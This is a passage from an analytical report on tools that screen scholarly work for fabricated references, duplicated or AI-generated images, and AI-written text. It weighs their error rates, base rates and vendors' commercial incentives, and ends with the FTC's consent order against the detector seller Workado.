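Now suppose that one paper in 277 contains a fabricated reference and that the checker always catches it. Among 277 papers, the checker flags the affected one. At an FPR of 1%, it also flags about 109 of the 276 clean ones, so under 1% of the flagged papers are affected. At 0.01%, it flags between one and two clean papers, and about 42% of the flagged papers are affected. The same calculation for the higher rates found by Nature and by Johnston gives:

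| Share of flagged papers that are affected | FPR of 1% per reference | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 paper in 277 affected (Lancet audit) | 0.9% | 7% | 42% |
| 1.6% affected (Nature's sample) | 4% | 25% | 77% |
| 25% affected (submissions to one journal) | 46% | 87% | 99% |

Screening submissions is therefore a much better use of a checker than searching a publisher's archive. At Johnston's journal, even a mediocre tool would be right about nearly half the papers it flags. In an archive of biomedical papers, the same tool would produce more than a hundred false alarms for each real case.

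False flags from reference checks also cluster among certain authors. A historian who cites archives and old books in several languages may have ten references flagged, while a computer scientist who cites only recent conference papers has none. A rule that treats three flags as proof of fabrication would mostly penalize authors whose sources the databases don't cover.

### Looking the reference up

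A person can check which of a reference checker's flags are correct, so the tool can be useful even with results like those at 1%, which would make a text detector useless. Nature's journalists first followed the link or DOI, then searched the web, and finally searched the cited journal's archives. If a journal volume is complete online and the article isn't in it, the reference is wrong, whatever score the software gave. The author can also show that the work exists by sending a copy.

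This makes labor the main problem with a high FPR. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to check their 2,530 flags at least twice each. If they worked full time, that is about an hour of work per flag. A publisher that receives 10,000 submissions a year with 50 references each would get about 5,000 false flags at an FPR of 1%, and 50 at 0.01%. The higher rate creates a real danger that editors will stop checking flags and trust the software.

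Of the 100 most suspicious publications in Nature's analysis, 13 remained unclear after checking, partly because they cited regional journals in other languages. Proving that a work doesn't exist is harder than proving that it does. An article's absence from the complete proceedings of the cited conference is strong evidence, whereas absence from Google Scholar proves little. Xu and colleagues checked such proceedings and confirmed that a supposed 2021 paper called "Heimdallr" had never appeared there.

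A search result can also mislead, because fabricated references are getting into the databases. When several papers cite the same nonexistent work, Google Scholar may create an entry for it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries, yet their method accepted a reference as valid if several papers had cited the same title. *CiteAudit*'s checker rejects a match if the only evidence is another paper's bibliography. A person checking a flagged reference should follow the same rule and look for the work itself, or at least its page on the publisher's site.

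Looking up a reference can establish that it is false, but not how it got into the paper or whether the author was dishonest. In January 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reported a dental journal article that cited a nonexistent Nature article under his name. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. One of the dental article's authors told Nature that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it had been included by accident during drafting. The journal issued a correction in March. Some authors have shown Springer Nature that a translation tool corrupted their references.

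### What a fabricated reference can cost

Publishers treat fabricated references very differently. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain them. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the manuscript, or ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Johnston bars authors from resubmitting the work to her journal. According to GPTZero, NeurIPS counts a hallucinated reference as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. Organizers of another conference, ACL 2026, found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted.

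arXiv has gone further, with a one-year ban for researchers who submit hallucinated references. Badalova and Mayr cite the ban as a sign that platforms are responding more firmly. Existing moderation had caught few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who don't routinely audit reference lists. The moderators are also short of time. Submissions have doubled in two years, and in October 2026 Gault (2026) reported that arXiv had begun to limit them. A year without arXiv is a serious penalty in fields where most researchers post their work there first, and one bad entry in a list of 50 could trigger it.

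Commentators disagree about when journals should retract published papers that contain hallucinated references. In a commentary on the Lancet audit, the former medical journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara call for journals to retract any such paper, because authors are responsible for everything in it. They expect the threat of retraction to make authors check their references. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, replies that the decision should depend on how much the paper's results rely on the reference. He and Mohammad Hosseini regard a nonexistent study in a systematic review as fabricated data, because the cited studies are the review's data.

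Topaz, who led the audit, also opposes automatic retraction. One paper in his sample had 18 apparently fabricated references out of 30, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and he thinks many of those were honest mistakes. Under Bauchner and Rivara's rule, journals would have to retract about 2,550 papers from this audit for one or two such references each. When the team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

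## Screening scientific images for duplication, alteration and AI generation

Image screeners look for duplicated images, alterations and AI-generated images. Some of their flags are as easy to check as a missing reference, while others are as hard to check as a flag on an essay. A product can be good at one task and poor at another, so a buyer needs evidence on each. Most of the evidence concerns micrographs, which are photographs taken through a microscope, and western blots, which show proteins as rows of dark bands. Biologists use both as data, so fabricating either kind of image means fabricating a result.

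### Key points, editing traces and classifiers

To find duplicates, software typically picks out key points, such as the corner of a cell or a speck of dust. It describes the area around each in numbers that change little when somebody rotates, resizes or brightens the image. If many key points in one panel match those in another, and a single rotation, shift or change of scale lines them up, the panels probably come from the same image.

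A paper with 50 panels has 1,225 pairs to compare. Imagetwin's database of published images grew to about 75 million during 2024, according to *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025). Comparing the same 50 panels with that database involves 3.75 billion possible pairs, so the software would produce nearly four false matches even if it wrongly matched only one pair in a billion. The search also can't find an image copied from a paper that isn't in the database, so Imagetwin separately compared the 608 articles in that study with each other.

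Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* that a region pasted in from another photograph often differs from its surroundings in noise, compression marks or lighting, and its edges may not fit. Forensic software shows these inconsistencies as a map that a trained person has to interpret. The three free forensic tools they tested on general photographs caught most of the fakes but also flagged many genuine ones.

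A fully generated image has no pasted region, and its noise may be consistent throughout, so detectors mostly rely on classifiers trained on real and generated images, much like the text detectors. These classifiers can fail on images from a generator they weren't trained on. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one research detector, trained on figures from a single image generator, was 98% accurate on that generator's figures but only 28% accurate on another's.

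Some images are hard to classify as either AI-generated or not. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist quoted in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026), points out that AI software may have denoised, enlarged or partly filled in a photograph taken with a camera. Whether a flag on such an image is wrong depends on what the journal allows, as it does with AI-polished prose.

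### What a person can check by eye

People can confirm a suspected duplicate well, but they are bad at finding duplicates in the first place. Proofig's *Transforming Submission and Review Processes* cites a 2025 study in which medical students found a median of 29% of duplications and researchers found 32%. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff at the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) confirm a match by laying one panel over the other in Photoshop and subtracting the colors, which leaves black wherever the two are identical.

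An editor who suspects that part of a figure was altered can compare it with the original file, but an editor checking a flag for AI generation may have only the image to judge. Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, showed 816 students real and generated images of mouse kidney tissue. Students who had worked with tissue images before classified 69.3% correctly and the others 54.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

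Images from newer generators are even harder to detect. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers, to judge 104 images. Half were genuine, and in the other half AI had changed the apparent result of the experiment. The reviewers called 38.5% of the altered images fake, and the same share of the genuine ones. Their judgments therefore gave no evidence of whether an image was altered, and an editor who checks an AI flag by looking at the image may be no closer to knowing whether it is right. The study kept only successful forgeries, so careless ones might be easier to spot.

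### How well the duplicate searches work

The best-known test of Imagetwin comes from Sholto David, who searches published papers for image problems. In *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* (2023), he checked the journal's 715 papers with relevant images, first by eye and then with Imagetwin. He found inappropriate duplications in 115 of them (16%). He found 41 of those only with the software, so he had missed at least 36% of the affected papers by eye.

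This shows that Imagetwin is useful, but not how often it errs. Its detection rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many of the 715 papers contain duplications, and the false alarms that David had to dismiss were not counted. Rittman, Tatarian and Gabrielson add in *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication* that the comparison could be biased because David did both the manual search and the check of the software's flags. He might, for example, have searched less carefully by eye because he knew the software would follow.

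Aquarius and colleagues used Imagetwin alongside manual checks on 608 animal studies of a type of stroke. They listed 250 papers as suspicious and later cleared seven of them. The team looked at the matches before listing a paper, so these figures don't give Imagetwin's false positive rate. They report that false positives fell as the company improved the software, but give no numbers. A clean report is weak evidence that a paper has no duplicates, because Imagetwin missed some duplications that people had found by eye, and scanning a whole PDF can give a different result from scanning a single high-resolution figure.

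The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) kept better records of what happened after a flag. Evanko's *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* reports that AACR editors ran Proofig on 1,367 manuscripts in 2021 and 2022, dismissed the matches they considered harmless, and sent authors queries about 207 manuscripts. Twelve of those queries turned out not to involve a duplication, so the software and editors together were right in 94% of the queries. Proofig's own precision was presumably lower, but calculating it would require the number of matches the editors dismissed.

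In a smaller test, five AACR editors checked 27 manuscripts by eye and then with Proofig. They found 5 duplications by eye, taking 8 minutes per manuscript, and 11 with the software, taking 4.4 minutes. Having already seen the manuscripts probably made the editors faster in the second round.

Duplicates are also common enough to be worth looking for. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) reports problematic figures in 3.8% of 20,621 papers examined by eye. In ASM's year with Imagetwin, 248 of the 2,627 manuscripts screened were affected, or 9.4%. ASM reports 3.9%, because it divided by all 6,416 manuscripts it had accepted, and concludes that duplication hasn't become more common. But software finds duplicates that people miss, so comparing the two studies can't show whether the problem has grown.

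### Proofig's error rates for AI-generated images

For AI-generated images, Proofig publishes error rates that look far better than anything in the independent research. Proofig's *AI-Generated Image Detection* gives these figures:

| Image type | Detection rate | FPR | Real images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 95.41% | 0.0093% | 200,000 |
| Western blots | 97.68% | 0.0020% | 250,000 |

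These rates imply about 19 false flags on the micrographs and five on the blots. If a paper contains 30 micrographs and 20 blots, all genuine, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is about 0.32%. A publisher that screens 10,000 such papers would wrongly flag about 32.

We can't tell whether that number is small without knowing how many papers contain generated images, which nobody knows. The table below assumes that each affected paper has one generated micrograph. The last column shows the results if Proofig's false positive rates were ten times as high on a journal's own papers as on the company's test images.

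| Share of papers with a generated image | Precision at Proofig's FPRs | Precision if the FPRs are ten times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23% | 3% |
| 1% | 75% | 23% |
| 10% | 97% | 77% |

With so many real images, chance has little effect on the measured FPRs. But the test images may not resemble the ones a journal receives. Proofig doesn't say where it got them, whether they had been through a journal's compression, or whether it had trained the detector on similar images. It also doesn't name the generators that made the AI images or say how many generators it tested. The company screens six kinds of image for AI generation, including medical scans and photographs of animals, but gives error rates for only two.

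Compression discards fine detail that a classifier may depend on. Hu and colleagues found that research detectors performed substantially worse on compressed, blurred or noisy figures. Proofig's detector was not among them and may perform better, but a rate measured on clean original files may not hold for figures taken from a published PDF.

Proofig's published rates have also changed. An earlier Proofig article gave a detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 0.02% for microscopy. According to the newer figures, the detector misses more than twice as many generated images and wrongly flags about half as many real ones. A higher threshold for flagging images would have that effect, but a different set of test images might too. Proofig, which sells its checks to both authors and journals, calls its false-positive rates "validated as very low" without saying who validated them.

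### What independent tests show

Nobody appears to have published an independent false-positive rate for Proofig or Imagetwin, either for AI-generated images or for duplicates. The low rates above are therefore the vendor's own claims.

Elisabeth Bik, the microbiologist who led the 2016 study, uses both products to look for duplicates and finds them very helpful. But she told Times Higher Education in August 2026 that both "have trouble" with AI-generated images. She said they often miss these images or flag them with low confidence, and may flag low-contrast images from older papers that are probably genuine. Chaturvedi and colleagues, who recommend screening for duplicates with tools like Imagetwin, also say that tools for detecting AI-generated images are not consistently reliable.

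Bik bases her view on experience, not a controlled test, but it carries weight because she doesn't object to the products themselves. Her view doesn't necessarily contradict Proofig's figures, because she blames much of the difficulty on the compression of published images, and Proofig may have tested cleaner ones. What little outside testing exists supports her view that the products miss AI-generated images. In *GAN-Blot*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) submitted one small set of synthetic blots to both products, and neither reported any as AI-generated.

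There is more evidence on general-purpose detectors, which an editor might be tempted to use because they are free. Gosselin (2024), in *AI Detectors are Poor Western Blot Classifiers*, tested three of them on 48 blots made with ChatGPT and 48 real ones published in 2015. He cropped every blot to four lanes, the vertical strips that each hold one sample, and then repeated the test with only two:

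| Detector | AI blots caught, four lanes | Real blots wrongly flagged, four lanes | AI blots caught, two lanes | Real blots wrongly flagged, two lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI | 46 | 22 | 28 | 4 |
| Hive Moderation | 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Illuminarty | 34 | 28 | 10 | 8 |

If AI had made 10% of the blots, at most 19% of the flags on four-lane images would be correct. Cropping out half of each image cut Is It AI's false flags on the same genuine blots from 22 to four. These tools are not built for scientific images, and they may have changed since 2024. Luo and colleagues tested two of them again in 2026, along with a third called AI or Not, which did best. It gave a randomly chosen altered image a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one 79% of the time.

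Research detectors, by contrast, mostly err by missing fake images. None of the nine that Hu and colleagues ran without extra training caught more than about 15% of generated scientific figures, and they wrongly flagged 0% to 11% of real ones. The most accurate detector in *AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reached 79.5% accuracy in telling real academic images from forged ones, but its average F1 score across the two classes was only about 45, roughly what a program would get by giving every image the more common label. The team also used high-resolution PNG files to avoid compression, so the results could be worse on published figures.

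### From a flag to the raw data

Journals have adopted these products mainly to catch duplicates and alterations before publication. ASM began using Imagetwin in 2023. In January 2024, *Science* announced that its six journals would use Proofig. The publisher MDPI was introducing Proofig in selected journals in 2025, according to its *Proofig AI* (2025). *Science* had not yet detected any AI-generated images with the tool when Creative Bloq's *Can you tell which is the AI-generated image?* appeared. It may have received none, or Proofig may have missed them.

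Many correct matches have an innocent explanation. A figure may show a whole cell and then a magnified part of it, an example given in *All Science journals will now do an AI-powered check for image fraud*, a news report reposted by Proofig. Authors may compare several treatments with the same control image, which is legitimate if they say so. Others forget to replace a placeholder while assembling a figure, or take the wrong file from a mislabeled folder. At AACR, authors described 63% of the queried duplications as unintentional and 28% as deliberate choices about presentation, though some of these accounts may be untrue.

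ASM's procedure during its pilot year shows how an editor can separate these cases from fraud:

1. Imagetwin scans the manuscript, and an image specialist looks at each match.
2. The specialist overlays the two images in Photoshop. A suspected duplication goes into the report only if it survives the scan, the visual check and the overlay.
3. The ethics team asks the authors to explain and, if necessary, to send the original data.
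4. Authors with a good explanation replace the image or state in the caption that they reused it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the journal's editors decide what to do.

Of the 2,627 manuscripts, 410 had a confirmed concern: 248 had duplications, 125 unacknowledged splicing and 37 uneven enhancement. Staff found the splicing and enhancement with other tools. Only 12 cases needed a decision by the editors, who asked for new experiments in three, accepted data from repeat experiments in three and revoked acceptance in six. If ASM had rejected every manuscript with a confirmed concern, it would have lost about 400 papers whose authors resolved the problems.

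*Science* runs Proofig on revised papers, and the editor reviews the report before asking the authors anything, according to a University of Rhode Island summary of the policy. During the trial, most authors had satisfactory explanations, but editor-in-chief Holden Thorp wrote that the tool also caught papers that should not be published. At MDPI, a staff member reviews every match. If the manipulation seems genuine, MDPI asks the authors for an explanation, the full image files and a replacement figure, and an editorial board member then reviews the case. MDPI may contact the authors' institution if the manipulation is extensive or looks intentional.

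Checking images before publication saves a lot of work. ASM spends an average of 1.5 hours resolving a concern before publication and up to ten hours afterward. Problems in published papers may also go uncorrected. Of the 243 problematic papers that Aquarius and colleagues identified, publishers had corrected 55 and retracted 19 by July 2025.

When an image is flagged as AI-generated, there is no second image to overlay on it, so the checker has to go almost straight to the raw data. Proofig itself tells users to treat such a flag as a reason to look closer and to check the image against the original data. Luo and colleagues want journals to require uncropped originals from everyone at submission, which would also spare honest authors from searching for them after an accusation.

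An author who has just submitted a paper should still have those files, so failing to produce them is a serious warning sign. After fifteen years, an author may have lost them for ordinary reasons. Bik also expects the software to wrongly flag low-contrast images in older papers. A paper's age may therefore explain both the flag and the missing files, in which case an editor would be wrong to treat the missing files as confirmation of the flag.

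## Weighing a vendor's claims against its interests

For several products, including Proofig and Turnitin, the most recent error rates come from the company that sells the software. Even an honestly reported figure can be a poor guide, because the vendor picked the test material, decided what counted as a flag and set the threshold. The vendor also sells more software when the figure looks good. Before relying on an advertised rate, a buyer should know how the vendor arrived at it and what the vendor would lose from a wrong flag.

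### Who pays, and who bears a wrong flag

The institution usually pays by subscription, so the vendor earns the same whether a flag is right or wrong. Correct flags help the institution enforce its rules, while the harm from wrong ones falls mainly on the writer.

A vendor's contract can leave it with almost no liability for false accusations. Originality.ai's *Terms And Conditions*, last amended in June 2026, do not guarantee accurate results and exclude liability for academic and disciplinary consequences. They cap any remaining liability at the customer's last three months of fees or CAD $100, whichever is greater. A university that pays CAD $40,000 a year could therefore recover about CAD $10,000 at most, however many students it had wrongly accused. If one of those students sued Originality.ai over the university's decision, the terms would require the university to pay for the company's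 defense.

A signed agreement overrides these standard terms, so a large customer can negotiate, and local law may limit what the terms exclude. The company's marketing pages rank last among the documents that make up the contract, so the terms prevail over any advertised accuracy rate that conflicts with them.

Originality.ai forbids customers to punish anyone solely because of a score. Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection*, a guide for users, warns that a score should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and GPTZero tells educators that its results "should not be used to punish students". This is good advice. It also protects the vendors, because if a university suspends a student on a score alone, the vendor can point out that the university ignored its instructions.

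The warnings are hard to reconcile with the advertising. On one page, GPTZero claims "99.9% accuracy rates across diverse datasets", then reminds readers that no detector is 100% accurate. On another page, it uses the same wording but gives the figure as 99%. On 10,000 texts, the first figure would mean 10 mistakes and the second 100.

Writers can also contribute to the product without being paid. A Turnitin contract clause, which the University of Ottawa hosts online, lets the company use submitted material to improve its products and develop new ones, including AI products, as long as this doesn't identify the student or the institution. West Texas A&M University's *Detecting AI Writing Using Turnitin*, however, tells instructors that students can't view their own AI score.

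### What a false accusation costs the vendor

Vendors still have a strong reason to avoid false flags, because customers leave over them. Baylor University let Turnitin's AI detection lapse at the end of 2023. Its *Turnitin AI Expiration* cites too much uncertainty, much of it about accuracy, and adds that many comparable universities had made the same decision. The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using the feature in September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) says that the price in US dollars, unreliability and bias outweighed the benefits. Waterloo also wrote that no product on the market could effectively identify AI text. That claim is too strong, given what Jabarian and Imas measured for Pangram the same year, but a vendor loses the sale even if the customer's reasons are wrong.

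Customers can also influence the terms. In July 2026 Turnitin was about to introduce new user terms on processing student work with AI tools. According to Piatt's *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes* (2026), a notice to staff at the University of Sussex, British higher education bodies jointly intervened the day before the launch. Turnitin paused the change and then confirmed it would not alter the terms during the 2026–27 academic year.

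Newer vendors compete on low false-positive rates. According to Emi, Pangram's training procedure penalizes errors on human text much more heavily than errors on AI text. Pangram also promotes outside tests of its error rates and concludes, on its page of third-party evaluations, that its internal testing "holds up to scrutiny". On its homepage, it quotes a customer who has "yet to experience a single false positive or false negative", which is less useful because a user who doesn't know where a text came from can't notice a false negative.

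A vendor that cares about its reputation will be quickest to fix mistakes that everyone can see. Pangram releases a model only if it classifies the Declaration of Independence, famous lines of literature and the company's own blog posts as human. Emi calls mistakes on such texts "embarrassing failures", and anyone could post one online within minutes. When a detector falsely flags a sophomore's essay, the student usually has no proof and the vendor may never hear about it. The vendor has to look for errors of this kind, as Pangram says it does with sets of hand-checked human writing.

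### Selling to writers and to those who check them

In June 2026 Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, agreed to buy GPTZero. Lichtenberg puts GPTZero's annual recurring revenue at $30 million. The price is not public, but a source told him the deal returned at least ten times the $13.5 million GPTZero had raised. By October GPTZero's two founders were leading a joint "authenticity" team inside Superhuman.

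Superhuman's acquisition of GPTZero makes more sense commercially than it first appears, though Washenko (2026), in *Superhuman has acquired AI authenticity service GPTZero*, calls it an "odd-seeming move" for a company that sells an AI writing assistant. Dina (2026), in *Superhuman buys GPTZero*, describes it as a bet that "made by a human" becomes a product. Superhuman says its tools "address both sides of the equation", meaning readers who want to know where a text came from and writers who want to use AI responsibly. Grammarly already had its own AI detector, which the company describes as one of its fastest-growing products.

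One risk is that GPTZero could flag text less often when it has been edited with Grammarly, its owner's writing assistant. There is no sign of this so far, and an outsider could check by making the same edits with Grammarly and with a rival and comparing the flag rates. A subtler conflict is that fear of a false flag creates demand for proof of authorship, which the same company sells. Grammarly Authorship and GPTZero's Replay both record how a document was written. Such a record is better evidence than a detector's score, so students may benefit from having one. But Superhuman now earns money from both detection and proof of authorship, and has less to lose than a company that sells only detection if students feel they need protection from detectors.

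Superhuman's sales pitch also relies on a high estimate of the amount of AI text. In its announcement, the company says that 50% of new online articles are mainly AI-generated and cites a tracking site's prediction that the internet will be entirely AI-generated in five years. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages was about 24%. Both figures could be right, since articles and web pages are different, but a buyer shouldn't use the vendor's figure as the base rate for its own essays or manuscripts.

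Proofig sells to both authors and journals. An honest author who runs the check before submission can replace a duplicated panel and save an editor hours of work, but a dishonest one can keep altering a figure until the software passes it. A student with a GPTZero account can do the same with an essay. Hiding the score from students, as at West Texas A&M, makes this harder, but it also prevents honest students from finding out whether the detector will flag their own prose.

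### Bundles, public scans and rankings

Turnitin sells its detector alongside the plagiarism check that universities already had. Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection Capabilities* describes the AI score as an addition to the Similarity Report, meant to give customers a "seamless experience". The feature comes only with certain licenses. The company also sells writing assistance. TechIntelPro's *Turnitin Launches Clarity to Promote Responsible AI in Education* describes a product with an AI assistant for students and a revision history for their teachers, plus AI detection for customers with the right license.

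A bundle spares the university a second contract and a second set of privacy checks. Instructors can also receive AI scores without anyone on campus having compared detectors, while a competitor has to persuade the university to buy another product. This may partly explain why so many universities adopted a detector that has had so little independent testing. They can still give up just the AI feature, as Baylor and Waterloo did.

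GPTZero has found customers through publicity. It scanned conference papers, published the fabricated references it found, and then worked with the ICLR 2026 conference to screen submissions. The sequence doesn't prove that the scans won the work, but it shows their commercial value to the company. The scans also helped the field by exposing real fabrications, but a company that scans for publicity tends not to report its tool's mistakes. GPTZero didn't publish how many genuine references it had flagged.

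Some websites that rank detectors earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys a subscription. These sites have little reason to recommend a free tool or advise against buying any detector, and they can earn the commission without testing the detectors on a large set of texts. GPTZero's advertising cites a ranking by the software review site G2, which placed it above Grammarly (now its sister product), and a comparison by Tom's Guide. A buyer can't learn from such a citation how many human texts the reviewers used or how the site makes its money. If the number of human texts is unknown, the ranking isn't evidence about the FPR, even if nobody paid for it.

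### How a vendor arrives at its rate

Advertised false positive rates differ by up to a factor of a hundred. Pangram quotes about 0.01%. In March 2025, Emi listed its competitors' stated rates: 0.2% for Copyleaks, 0.51% for Turnitin and 1% for GPTZero. GPTZero has since advertised 0.08% on one benchmark.

Emi then compares Turnitin's false positive rate with Pangram's rate of 0.004% for academic essays, and calculates that if a university received 100,000 human-written papers a year, Turnitin would wrongly flag about 500 of them and Pangram four. But each company measured its own product on its own texts, so the real gap could be smaller if Turnitin's essays were harder to classify than Pangram's, or larger if they were easier.

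Even within one company, the error rate depends on the choice of test texts. Pangram's 1 in 10,000 is an overall figure for many kinds of writing, and its rate for recipes is 23 times as high. The quality of the texts matters too. Pangram's engineers once trained a model on Wikipedia articles, and it did very well on the large test set but badly on a smaller set of articles they had collected by hand. The human articles in the large dataset had an odd format for the phonetic spelling of names, and the model had learned to rely on that. It would have been useless to a customer. Pangram caught the problem because it also kept the smaller set, and it deserves credit for publishing the story.

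A vendor also chooses what counts as a flag, and at what threshold. Emi writes that Pangram used millions of documents to choose a threshold that keeps misses reasonable without allowing more false flags. Another company may balance the two errors differently.

The measured rates for GPTZero show how much these choices matter:

| Who measured GPTZero's FPR | Human texts | What counted as a flag | FPR |
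|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, by March 2025 | Part of a set its staff had checked by hand | Not given | 2.01% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 published passages from before 2020 | Average sentence score of 0.5 or more | 0.71% |
| GPTZero, December 2025 model | The same 1,992 passages | Document label | 0.05% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | "AI", high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% |
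| Isley and colleagues | The same essays | "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% |

GPTZero's false positive rate on the same passages fell from 0.71% to 0.05% with a newer model and a different output. In another comparison, which kept both the essays and the model the same, a broader definition of a flag raised the rate at least fivefold. GPTZero could truthfully advertise the lower figure in each case, and a competitor that wanted to make it look bad could truthfully advertise the higher one.

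Pangram's claim has held up well in one large outside test and less well in another. On Visokay and colleagues' old web pages, the rate was almost exactly 1 in 10,000, even with "mixed" results counted as flags. On the admissions essays, counted the same way, it was up to 2.8%.

### Why 2.01% and zero can both be right

Pangram found a false positive rate of 2.01% for GPTZero, while Epoch AI found no false flags from GPTZero on 495 human-written passages. Chance doesn't explain the gap. If GPTZero's true rate on Epoch AI's passages had been 2.01%, the probability of no flags would have been 0.9799^495, or about one in 23,000.

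The two tests measured different things, however. They were more than a year apart, and GPTZero changed its product in that time. Epoch AI used published prose by well-known writers, while Pangram used documents from its "VIP" sets of human writing, which engineers or labelers collect and inspect by hand. Emi doesn't say how many documents Pangram used, what genres they were, or which of GPTZero's outputs it counted. The dispute over Jabarian and Imas's test showed that using the average of the sentence scores instead of the document label can change the result a great deal.

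The comparison also favored Pangram. Before releasing a model, the company checks that its FPR has not risen on these same sets, which GPTZero's developers had never seen. Emi doesn't report Pangram's own rate on the documents used for the comparison, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. The 2.01% may well be accurate for GPTZero on those documents in early 2025, but it is weak evidence of how often GPTZero flags honest students today. Epoch AI's zero is also limited as evidence about students, because it comes from the work of published authors.

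A buyer who sees a competitor's unflattering figure for a detector should treat it as a reason to run a test. The detector may wrongly flag some kind of human writing as AI-generated, and the buyer can check how it handles writing of that kind.

### The case against Workado

The claims above at least rest on tests of the products they describe. But Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, advertised a rate that applied to a different use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against the company in April 2025.

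According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado told marketers, students and other writers that its AI Content Detector could recognize AI text with 98.3% accuracy, including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also claimed to have trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. Workado had not trained it. It used a free model that two Norwegian students had built for an undergraduate thesis and trained only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado never tested the model on the marketing copy that its customers submitted. From September 2023 to August 2024, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

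The students had described their model honestly. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, by Sivesind and Winje, reports an accuracy of 98.2% and makes clear that this applies to the kind of abstracts used in training. Even on those abstracts, false flags were fairly common. The model caught 99.7% of the AI abstracts with 96.8% precision, which on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts means a false positive rate of about 3.3%.

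The model did much worse on other kinds of text. The students' best accuracy on a mix of human and AI non-academic texts was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI ones. When the FTC announced the case, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the model's detection rate for AI texts, not its overall accuracy. If the 74.5% and 53.2% figures come from one balanced test, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the human texts (its FPR), whereas a coin toss would flag half.

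The tool was still a bad buy. If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 texts, a detector with those error rates would catch 532 of the AI texts, miss 468 and wrongly flag about 380 human ones, so roughly two in five flags would be wrong.

Workado also sold to both sides more openly than any company discussed above. Its advertisements warned that professors and search engines might mark down writing that looked like AI, and offered a paraphrasing tool to fix it. A later version promised to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". False positives could also bring in sales, since customers whose own prose was flagged might pay to have it rewritten. The company presented these errors as a strength, advertising that the detector would "flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

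### What the consent order does and does not establish

Workado settled, and the FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, 2025, covers any product the company sells for detecting AI-generated or AI-altered content, including images. Workado may not claim that such a product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep the test data behind each claim, along with records of how it kept training and test texts apart and why the test texts suit the expected use. It must also report to the FTC on its compliance and email its subscribers about the settlement. The FTC drafted the email, which gives none of the measured error rates and ends with the hope that customers will keep using the tool to improve their writing. The order runs for 20 years and doesn't require Workado to pay anything.

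A consent order is an agreement, and no court tested the allegations, which Workado neither admitted nor denied. The FTC files such a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, a lower standard than proof. The order is therefore not a legal finding that the detector was inaccurate or that anyone was harmed. It doesn't assess how well Workado's current product works, and it doesn't bind other vendors.

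Once final, a consent order has the force of law for the company's future conduct, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. The evidence against Workado's claim is strong regardless of the case's legal status, because anyone can read the students' description of what they trained the model on.

The final order is weaker than the one the FTC first described. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the FTC said Workado would have to post a statement of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't require this, although one of its definitions still mentions a provision on a "Public Statement". The FTC wrote to commenters that it was issuing the order "without any modifications", so the difference remains unexplained. Customers lose the most, because Workado has to keep its evidence but doesn't have to show it to them.

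The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) supported the order but wanted Workado to submit its detector to independent testing, as did the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The FTC declined, replying that the order already required sufficient evidence, which could include independent tests. It then approved the order 3–0.

A 20-year order also may not last 20 years. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools. The FTC concluded that the alleged facts didn't amount to a violation of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. It acted under a White House plan that calls for a review of all FTC final orders. The Rytr case didn't concern accuracy claims for a detector, so it doesn't show that the Workado order will also be set aside, but a buyer shouldn't count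 on the FTC to police such claims.

### Researchers who depend on the vendor

The FTC could show the gap between 98% and 53% because the students had published their model and its results. The leading commercial detectors are closed, so outsiders can test them only through an account or an automated connection that the vendor provides. Pangram has investors, yet Emi writes that running its full benchmark on competitors' products would be prohibitively expensive. A university team that wants to score tens of thousands of essays will often need free access from the vendor.

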